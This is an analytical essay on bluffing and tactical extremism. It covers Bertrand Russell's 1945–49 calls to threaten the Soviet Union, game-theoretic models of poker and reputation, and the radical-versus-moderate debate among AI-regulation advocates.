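Russell also wanted a world government and thought the Soviet Union stood in its way. He looked first to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international authority to control atomic energy, the United States to give up its bombs, and other countries to agree not to make any. The Soviet Union rejected it. At least twelve times between 1945 and 1949, Russell proposed pressuring the Soviets to accept international control, according to Hayhurst's *Russell's Anti-Communist Rhetoric Before and After Stalin's Death* (1991).

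Over time, Russell changed both what he proposed and what he expected the Soviets to do, as Perkins documents in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994).

| Date | Audience | What Russell wrote or said | Would the Soviet Union give way? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Letter to Gamel Brenan, a friend | Only an American war on Russia could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it | He didn't propose a threat |
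| October 1945 | Readers of *Cavalcade* | Invite it to join a confederation, and go to war if it refuses | No estimate |
| 24 November 1947 | Letter to Albert Einstein | The only hope of peace is to frighten Russia | The hope is "slender" |
| 3 December 1947 | Royal Empire Society | Tell Russia to join an alliance or face war | Probably |
| March 1948 | Readers of *The New Leader* | Threaten war | No opinion |
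| May 1948 | Letter to Walter Marseille | War would be worth while | No, not without war |
| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School | Strengthen the West until Russia sees it can't win a war | He hoped so |
| September 1949 | Readers of *The New Leader* | Insist on international control, "even to the point of war" | It might become "more amenable" |

In late 1947, Russell was more hopeful in public than in private. Nine days after telling Einstein there was only a slender hope of peace, he told the Royal Empire Society that he was inclined to think Russia would agree.

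His letter to Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley, is the most warlike. In *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, Russell (1948) expected the Red Army to overrun Western Europe if war came soon. He thought the Soviets would send nearly all the educated people there to labour camps, where most would die, and that the first atomic bombs would have to fall on Western Europe because Russia was out of reach. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he wrote. He didn't think the Russians would yield without war, but hoped he was wrong.

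The talk at Westminster School caused more trouble at the time. When someone asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, Russell said the alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in" were a war before Russia had atomic bombs, a much worse war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two was clear, at least to him.

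*The Observer* ran the headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb". Half a century later, Nigel Lawson, a pupil at the school who went on to become Britain's chancellor, remembered the talk as a call for an American nuclear attack. Both left out the condition about Russian policy, which Russell thought so important that he had it italicized in the printed version.

When Russell's September 1949 article appeared, the West didn't yet know that the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August. Once the West found out, the prospect of a quick and easy victory was gone, and Russell largely stopped recommending the threat.

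### Is threatening war the same as advocating it?

Perkins distinguishes three positions that people often run together when they accuse Russell of advocating preventive war.

- **Unconditional:** the West ought to attack the Soviet Union now or soon.
- **Conditional, expecting agreement:** the West ought to attack unless the Soviet Union accepts international control under threat of war, and it will probably accept.
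- **Conditional, expecting refusal:** the West ought to make the same threat and carry it out, though the Soviet Union will probably refuse.

Perkins finds that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly argued for a threat he expected to work, and that in the letter to Marseille he privately argued for one he expected to fail. Perkins thinks Russell never advocated an unconditional attack.

The two conditional positions differ in how likely the speaker thinks war is. If Russell thought there was an 80% chance that Stalin would give way, he was accepting a 20% chance of war by recommending the threat. If he thought the chance was only 10%, he was accepting a 90% chance of war, although the message to Stalin would have been the same.

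In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz argues that Russell didn't publicly advocate preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he may face the death penalty if he doesn't confess. The officer is trying to get a confession, unlike a prosecutor who asks for the death penalty after the verdict and wants the execution. On this view, Russell's threat was meant to prevent war, however likely he thought it was to succeed.

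Blitz contrasts this with von Neumann's remark, which he considers a real example of advocating preventive war.

In *Russell and Preventive War*, his reply to Blitz, Perkins accepts much of this but says it makes Russell's policy sound too harmless. Russell wanted the West to go to war if the Soviets refused, and someone who recommends this while expecting them to refuse might as well be recommending war.

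The two men disagree less about what Russell proposed than about what to call it, and Perkins says he doesn't mind if people call it preventive war. But Perkins is right that the expected answer matters, because if the police officer knows the suspect will never confess, he can't excuse the execution by saying he only wanted a confession.

Another critic, Douglas Lackey, argued that the condition hardly mattered, because Russell was demanding that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty. Perkins answers that the Soviet Union would have lost only the right to arm itself and make war, and could have remained socialist. Perkins describes Russell's public offer fairly, but Russell wrote to Marseille that "Communism must be wiped out". If Stalin had suspected this was the real aim, he would have had little reason to think accepting inspectors would make him safe.

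### Russell's denials

Eight days after the Westminster talk, Russell denied that he had urged immediate war. In 1951 he wrote to the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped threats might persuade the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. Two years later he told *The Nation* that the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war was "a Communist invention". Perkins and Blitz think these denials were accurate if preventive war means an immediate, unconditional attack.

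Russell's account became less reliable after Marseille published the 1948 letter in 1954. In a 1959 BBC interview, John Freeman asked whether he had advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union. "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it," Russell replied. He said he had wanted to put great pressure on Russia to accept the Baruch Plan and had thought it would probably give way. But he also said that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

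Later that year Russell wrote that, when he made his denial in 1953, he had completely forgotten ever favouring such threats. Yet in that denial he had referred readers to his 1951 letter, which described the threats. In his 1969 autobiography he claimed that he had thought in 1948 that Russia was very likely to yield, the opposite of what he had told Marseille.

Perkins suspects that Russell wanted to hide how harsh the letter to Marseille was, because by then he was a leader of the peace movement. Blitz thinks that critics wore Russell down until he accepted their muddled description of his views. Whichever is right, Russell's letters and articles from the 1940s are better evidence of what he meant than his memories of them.

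### Bluff or belief?

One way to tell a bluff from a belief is to compare what someone says in public with what he says in private. If the resident who demands a speed limit of 20 is bluffing, we would expect her to tell her husband that she would be happy with 30.

Russell did nearly the reverse, taking a milder position in public than in private. In public he wanted to threaten war and said the threat would probably work, but he privately told Brenan that only a war could save the world and told Marseille that the Russians wouldn't yield without one. People can exaggerate in private letters too, especially when they are angry or frightened, and Blitz treats the letter to Brenan as an expression of gloom. Blitz blames the Soviet blockade of Berlin for the tone of the letter to Marseille. The Soviets were already interfering with traffic into the city when Russell wrote that letter, but the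 full blockade didn't begin until late June, seven weeks later.

We can't make the same comparison for von Neumann's remark, because nobody knows whether he made it in public or in private. Blair quotes no letter or memorandum in which von Neumann recommends an attack. Such a document would be much better evidence of what he believed, since he would have had little reason to pretend in a secret paper for the Air Force.

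Someone who is bluffing may also tell different audiences different things. Russell made much the same proposal to magazine readers in Britain and America and to the Royal Empire Society. He was gentler in the House of Lords in November 1945, when he said the Soviets would surely see the case for international control if someone put it to them convincingly. Most other changes in his position followed events, such as the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, rather than a change of audience.

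Acts are harder to fake than words, but they show that someone is sincere only if a bluffer would avoid them. Von Neumann helped design the hydrogen bomb and led the panel that set the direction of the American long-range missile program. Someone who wanted to attack the Soviet Union would do this work, but so would someone who only wanted to deter it.

Russell had no weapons to build, but he did ask military strategists about timing, and he reported their views in a private letter to Marseille. The strategists thought the next two years would be the most dangerous, and that in a few years the West would be stronger and the Soviet Union still wouldn't have atomic bombs. This had persuaded him that it might be better to wait. If he had only wanted to sound frightening, he would have had little reason to revise the timing of the war in a private letter.

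Both men gave up the threat once the enemy could retaliate, as we would expect if they had weighed the consequences of a real war. This is weaker evidence that they meant it, because a bluffer might also have stopped then, when fewer people would have believed him.

Russell probably meant his threat, in the sense that he was willing to see the West carry it out, but he didn't want war for its own sake. In an April 1948 article that Blitz analyses, he ranked a stable division of the world above an early war ending in American victory. So his stated position went beyond his ideal point, as a tactical extremist's does.

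Von Neumann probably favoured a preventive war in the late 1940s, but it is much less certain that he wanted one in 1950 as urgently as the remark implies.

### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet Union never accepted the Baruch Plan. It backed the takeover of Czechoslovakia, blockaded West Berlin until May 1949 and built its own atomic bomb. No evidence connects any of these decisions to what von Neumann or Russell said.

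The Soviets could easily have heard about Russell's Westminster talk, because the *Daily Worker*, the British Communist Party's newspaper, reported it under the headline "Earl Russell Calls for Atom War". Anyone in Moscow who relied on that headline would have learned of a threat but not how to avoid it.

But Russell didn't speak for any government, and the Soviet leaders had better reasons to worry about an American attack. Perkins mentions that in the same years the Pentagon secretly drew up plans for surprise nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. If fear of an attack did influence Stalin, that fear probably came more from American bombers and bases than from Russell's speeches.

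We also cannot tell whether either man made deterrence look moderate to Americans. In April 1950 NSC-68, a major statement of American strategy, rejected preventive war and said that a surprise attack would be "repugnant to many Americans". It gave its own reasons, warning that the responsibility for such an attack would be morally corrosive and that even victory would do little to settle the ideological conflict.

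No Western government ever delivered Russell's ultimatum, so the Soviet refusal of the Baruch Plan doesn't show that he was wrong about threats. The American diplomat George Kennan expected such threats to fail. Blitz quotes a 1947 article in which Kennan warned that threatening gestures could leave the Kremlin unable to yield, even when it saw that yielding was sensible, because it would lose too much prestige. He recommended staying "cool and collected" and making demands that the Soviets could accept without humiliation. Russell seems never to have answered him.

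## When does a bluff of this kind work?

Russell said that anyone who makes a threat must be prepared to have the bluff called. Poker players take that risk many times in an evening, and von Neumann worked out how often they should bluff. He told the mathematician Jacob Bronowski that chess is only a form of computation, because there is always a right move. The Forward's *This Jewish mathematician understood why Trump is a terrible poker player* quotes him as adding, "Real life consists of bluffing, of little tactics".

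### How often to bluff at poker

Suppose there is 100 in the pot and Dora bets 50. Emil can fold, which costs him nothing more, or call by putting in 50 of his own. If he calls a bluff, he wins 150, which is the pot plus her bet. If he calls and she has the better hand, he loses 50. When a share f of her bets are bluffs, calling gains him on average

150f − 50(1 − f) = 200f − 50

If a quarter of Dora's bets are bluffs, Emil's average gain from calling is zero, so he does equally well by calling or folding. If a third were bluffs, he would gain about 17 on average by calling, so he should call every bet, and Dora would lose 50 on each bluff. If only a tenth were bluffs, he would lose 30 on average by calling, so he should always fold, and Dora could profit by bluffing more.

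Emil also has to call at the right rate. A bluff wins Dora 100 if he folds and loses her 50 if he calls, so she breaks even on bluffs when he calls two thirds of the time. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* gives the general rule. If the pot is K times the bet, the bettor should bluff once for every K + 1 good bets, and the opponent should call with probability K/(1 + K).

Dora's bluffs only break even, but she bluffs because it makes her good hands win more. Emil can't tell her bluffs from her good hands, so he calls some of the good ones, and her good hands win 133 on average. If she never bluffed, he would fold to every bet and her good hands would win only 100.

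Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern analysed bluffing in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). In their simplified poker, each player gets a random number between 0 and 1 instead of cards, and the higher number wins. The first player either bets or checks. After a check, both players show their hands without betting. *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, gives the solution for any bet size. If the bet is half the pot, as in Dora's case, the first player should bet with the best 30% of hands and the worst 10%, so a quarter of the bets are again bluffs.

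A player gives up less by bluffing with a terrible hand than with a middling one, because a terrible hand will almost never win without a bet and a middling one might.

In *Bluffing as a mixed strategy*, Norman shows that this solution no longer holds if the first player can choose among many bet sizes. In his replacement, a player with a weak hand still bluffs, but partly at random.

### How threats differ from bets

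Deterrent threats can sometimes work with a much higher share of bluffs than poker bets can. The attacker in the island example stays home if he thinks more than a quarter of such threats are sincere, so nearly three quarters could be bluffs. If he would lose 990 from retaliation instead of 30, nearly 99 in 100 could be bluffs.

In poker, the share of bluffs can never reach half, however large the bet. A larger bet also gives Emil more to gain by calling, because he wins Dora's bet as well as the pot when he catches a bluff. But an attacker who exposes a bluff wins only the island, so a more terrible threat doesn't increase what he can gain.

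A poker player may play hundreds of hands against the same opponent and see her cards whenever he calls, but a government might make only eight threats in twenty years. If the other side complies with six of them, nobody learns whether those six were bluffs. If the government then carries out one of the other two and drops the last, an enemy has two cases from which to estimate how often it bluffs, and even the dropped threat may have been sincere when it was made.

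A speaker whose bluff is called can also lose much more than she staked. Dora loses 50 and waits for the next hand, but a leader who moves troops to support a bluff may end up at war because the enemy attacks them first, or because she can't bear to withdraw them. The poker player's rule about bluffing with the worst hand doesn't apply to countries either. Dora loses the same 50 whether her losing hand is middling or terrible, but a country with a terrible army has more to lose than one with a middling army if its bluff leads to war.

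### When talk is informative

When Dora plays cards against Emil, anything she says about her hand is worthless to him, because whatever she gains, he loses. Political opponents usually share some interests, such as avoiding a war, so they can sometimes learn from what the other says. The economists Farrell and Rabin suspect that people share most information without costly signals.

Suppose the village resident has watched the road for a year and knows how dangerous it is. The councillors know only that the right speed limit lies between 30 and 50, with every figure equally likely. She always wants a limit 2 lower than the one they would choose if they knew what she knows, and they know this.

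If the councillors took her figures at face value, she would name a limit 2 below the right one. If they learned to add 2, she would take off 4, and they would have to add 4. Because each correction would lead her to understate further, she can't credibly give an exact figure.

She can still tell them something vaguer. Suppose she says "dangerous" when the right limit is below 44 and "fairly safe" when it is above. The councillors choose the middle of whichever range she indicates, so they set the limit at 37 or 47. If the right limit is exactly 44, she wants 42, which is 5 away from both 37 and 47. If the right limit is lower than 44, she prefers 37, and if it is higher, she prefers 47, so she has no reason to lie.

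If she wanted a limit only 1 lower than the councillors did, she could believably distinguish three levels of danger, but if she wanted one at least 5 lower, they would learn nothing from what she said.

The example applies a model from *Strategic Information Transmission*, by the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982). They showed that a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's can reveal only which range the truth lies in, and that talk is more informative when the two have more similar preferences. Enemies' interests may differ so much that they learn nothing from talk. Trager (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, notes that threats that require no direct sacrifice sometimes can't change an adversary's beliefs when relations are very hostile.

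### Reputations for honesty and toughness

Talk can be believable if the speaker has something to lose later. Trager cites the political scientist Anne Sartori, who describes how a state's need to keep its bargaining reputation makes its threats more credible.

For example, suppose a government would gain 5 from a successful bluff over fishing rights, and the other side has an even chance of detecting it. If the bluff is detected, others won't believe the government's next threat, so it will lose 20 if a serious dispute arises before they forget. On average, the bluff gains 2.5 and loses 10 times the chance of such a dispute. Honesty is therefore better if that chance is above one in four.

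An honest government will sometimes concede a minor dispute, such as one over fishing rights, so that others believe what it says in a major one, such as a dispute over territory. But others may see the concession as weakness, and in some models a single retreat is ruinous.

Suppose ten neighbours decide in turn whether to attack a defender who has ten islands, each neighbour aiming to seize a different one. A neighbour who attacks gains 1 if she gives way and loses 1 if she fights. She loses 2 by giving up an island and 3 by fighting for it. If everyone is certain of this, all ten attack. She won't fight the tenth neighbour, because fighting loses her more than giving way and there is nobody left to deter. Fighting the ninth therefore can't deter the tenth, so she won't fight the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier neighbour. The economist Reinhard Selten described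 this problem using a chain of shops facing new competitors.

The result changes in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), where the competitors think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys a fight. Similarly, if the neighbours think there is a 10% chance that the defender enjoys a fight, the first seven don't attack, because they know that even an ordinary defender would probably fight them to keep the others unsure which kind it is.

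The eighth neighbour attacks because an ordinary defender with only two neighbours left to impress would fight just one time in three. If the defender fights, the last two raise their estimate of the chance that she is not ordinary from 10% to 25%, and the ninth can't decide whether to attack. If she ever gives way, all the remaining neighbours conclude that she is ordinary and attack.

Even a 1% chance that the defender isn't perfectly calculating would keep out all but the last six neighbours, however many there were. This is awkward for a leader who wants to seem perfectly calculating, since the defender does best if others aren't quite sure that she is. She needs this doubt because everybody knows which neighbour is the last. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) shows that a firm facing an endless series of possible competitors can make its threats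 credible without it, although that is only one of many possible outcomes.

Milgrom and Roberts also explain why the number of competitors matters. If a firm has only one possible competitor, that competitor can enter the market and call its bluff, since sharing the market usually pays the firm better than a price war. If more competitors might follow, the firm can recover its losses from a price war by scaring them off. In their example, Procter & Gamble started fierce price wars with Maxwell House when it brought its Folgers coffee to the eastern United States. Those wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision to stay out of New York City.

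Whether countries judge each other this way is less certain. *Multiple audiences and reputation building in international conflicts* notes that the theory still has advocates and critics. The paper argues that a state has reason to build a reputation for resolve if it faces several rivals and has failed in past disputes.

### When listeners know that a demand is tactical

When people repeatedly demand more than they want, others learn to discount their demands, as Soviet officials discounted Nixon's threats. The Forward argued in 2025 that foreign leaders had learned to discount Trump's tariffs because he so often reversed them. But Denmark still negotiated after he threatened tariffs over Greenland in 2026, so a government may take a threat seriously even if it expects a retreat.

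An extreme demand can work even when the other side discounts it. If the councillors always split the difference, or if hearing 20 makes 30 look mild, the resident may gain even when they know what she is doing. In the anchoring experiments described earlier, people reacted to a range they knew came from a phone number. But if she needs the councillors to believe she would reject 30 and take them to court, the tactic fails once they know she wouldn't.

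When people are known to exaggerate, those who mean what they say are also hurt. If half of the residents who ask for 20 really want it and the other half would be happy with 30, a councillor who can't tell them apart will guess 25 on average. The residents who really want 20 then have no simple way to ask for it.

In 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, American protesters took up the slogan "defund the police". Some wanted to abolish the police, while many others wanted to move part of their budget to social services. Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez defended the wording, saying that activists had tried for years to start a national conversation and that milder words such as "reallocate" hadn't done it.

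The slogan did start a conversation, but Republicans used it against Democrats in general. Moderate Democrats spent much of the next two years disowning a demand most of them had never made. Polls found the slogan unpopular even among Black voters who supported moving money to other services.

A speaker who relies on listeners to discount an extreme demand can't control how much they discount it. Defenders of "defund the police" who explained that "defund" didn't mean "abolish" were asking the public to discount the slogan. Their opponents preferred to take it literally, and could point to activists who meant it that way.

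The best defense of the slogan is that politicians had ignored milder requests, and that people who wanted to abolish the police would have misled the public by asking for less. Critics can answer that drawing attention to a demand does little good if most supporters don't share it. Nobody knows how a milder slogan would have done that summer. The experiments on radical flanks give some reason to side with the critics, because the moderates who benefited in them were a separate group from the radicals, whereas in 2020 the two often used the same words.

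### The dispute over AI policy

Advocates of AI regulation have had a similar argument in recent years. Many of them think advanced AI could kill everyone, but they disagree about what to ask for. *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate* uses "radicals" for those, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want costly restrictions on AI development, and "moderates" for those who look for fairly cheap precautions that AI companies could adopt.

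One argument for radical demands is that moderate ones can do harm. *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect* gives the example of explorers in a cave that is starting to collapse. Some want to go deeper and some want to leave. A third group then proposes going deeper with helmets on, which makes leaving look extreme.

This could be a compromise effect, with the helmets as the middle option. It can't be a range effect, because adding a middle option doesn't move the ends of the range. If the explorers were going to go deeper anyway, though, the helmets are an improvement. Whether the moderates do harm depends on what the group would have chosen without them.

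Radicals also point to their success with politicians. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 backed its campaign on extinction risks, superintelligence and binding regulation. Some people had advised the group to talk about current issues instead.

These figures are good evidence that a politician can hear about extinction without dismissing the speaker. They are weaker evidence that the radical message works better than a milder one, since nobody gave the milder message to a similar group of lawmakers. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting may also be more sympathetic than those who don't, and backing a campaign commits them to less than voting for a law.

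Opponents of radical demands worry that such demands discredit moderate ones by association. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Some people in Washington have mentioned this proposal in ways that made milder rules seem reasonable, while others have treated it as proof that people worried about AI are not worth listening to. Officials who can't study every proposal may judge one by the others they associate with it.

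The moderates also argue that small measures make larger ones easier. If a government requires AI companies to report on their most powerful models, it has to create an office to read the reports, and a later law can give that office more power. The radicals can reply that small measures are also easy to undo. President Biden ordered such reporting in 2023, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The radicals can add that companies opposed to regulation will call almost any rule extreme, so asking for less offers little protection. The moderates' best answer is that a small request is harder for those companies to portray as extreme.

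Events may matter more than either approach. Leong (2026) wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* that a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, had "blown the Overton window right open". But Leong warned that the opening might not last, as it hadn't after the launch of ChatGPT. If so, advocates may gain more by having a proposal ready for the next such event than by trying to move the window themselves.

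### The objection from honesty

Many of the radicals in this dispute mean what they say. The advocates who hide their views for tactical reasons are more often moderates, who ask for less than they want. Leahy and Gabe say that many people in AI safety privately believe all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly endorse company safety policies because a halt seems infeasible. They consider this lying, whatever the intention, because it predictably misleads people.

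Leahy and Gabe argue that keeping quiet is also bad strategy. When they call for a halt, people tell them that most of the field disagrees, so each person who keeps quiet makes it harder for the others to speak. MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* adds that listeners follow the speaker's attitude, and respond better to someone who treats the danger as obvious than to someone who seems ashamed of believing in it.

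A commenter on Leahy and Gabe's essay gives the best reply. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. This isn't dishonest unless they hide that they would prefer $20. The commenter also objects that most people don't use the word "lie" for keeping quiet about a belief.

The reply is a defence only for people who say openly that the policy they back is their second choice. But openness has a drawback here too, because an official who learns that the advocates of a reporting rule really want to halt AI may see the rule as a first step towards a halt and oppose it for that reason.

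Leahy and Gabe's standard also counts against demanding more than one wants. A resident who says she won't be satisfied with anything above 20 is misleading the council if she would be delighted with 30. She has a better defence if everyone treats her figure as an opening bid. A seller who asks 9,000 euros for a car isn't lying about the least he would take, because buyers know that sellers open high. That defence wouldn't cover a false claim that a limit of 30 would be deadly, since the councillors would take it as a factual claim about the road.

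Candour also has a practical argument in its favour. If the resident asks for a limit of 20 when she hopes for 30, her neighbours will tell her what is wrong with 20, and she won't find out what they think of 30.

### When one statement reaches several audiences

Suppose a union leader would settle for a 7% raise but announces that his members will strike unless they get at least 11%. The employer hears a threat, as the leader intended, but the members hear a promise of 11% and customers hear a warning to find another supplier. If the customers leave, the employer has less money for any raise.

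The union leader could threaten the employer in private. Trager notes that scholars have found several ways enemies can learn from private threats. But if the leader quietly tells the employer that 7% would do, someone may repeat it to the members. And if he threatens a strike only in private, he loses less face by backing down, so the employer has less reason to believe him.

A speaker may also reach people he never had in mind. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes reactions to a violent attack inspired by the movement's warnings about AI. People within the movement condemned the attack, while some of the wider public who disliked AI celebrated it. The article suggests that this may have been a foreseeable result of warning the public before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. Those warnings were sincere, so the danger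 isn't limited to bluffs, but a speaker who exaggerates a threat for effect has less excuse when someone acts on the exaggeration.

### When the speaker can't drop the pose

Suppose 600 of the union's 1,000 members would have accepted a 7% raise at the start. After months of speeches calling anything below 11% an insult, only 400 would accept it. The employer now offers 7%, which is all the leader wanted, and the members vote it down.

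This helps him up to a point. An employer who sees that the leader can't get his members to accept 7% may offer 9%, just as a buyer may pay more when Schelling's hardline delegate can't accept less. But the leader is no longer bluffing. If the employer can't afford more than 9% and the members hold out for 11%, there will be a strike that neither the leader nor the employer wanted.

A movement can similarly forget that its public position was a tactic. People who join because of its public demands may never learn that the founders wanted something else. After a few years these newcomers may outnumber the founders, and most of the movement may sincerely hold the position that began as a tactic. This can happen whether a movement exaggerates or understates its aims.

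The trap is worse when both sides have a reputation to protect. In one version of Kreps and Wilson's model, a chain and a single competitor are both in this position. Each may keep fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, even if it was almost certain from the start that both would lose money in the short run.

The union leader could have kept a way out by demanding "a substantial raise" instead of 11%. He could then have presented 7% as a victory. But the vaguer demand would also have been easier for the employer to meet with 4%.
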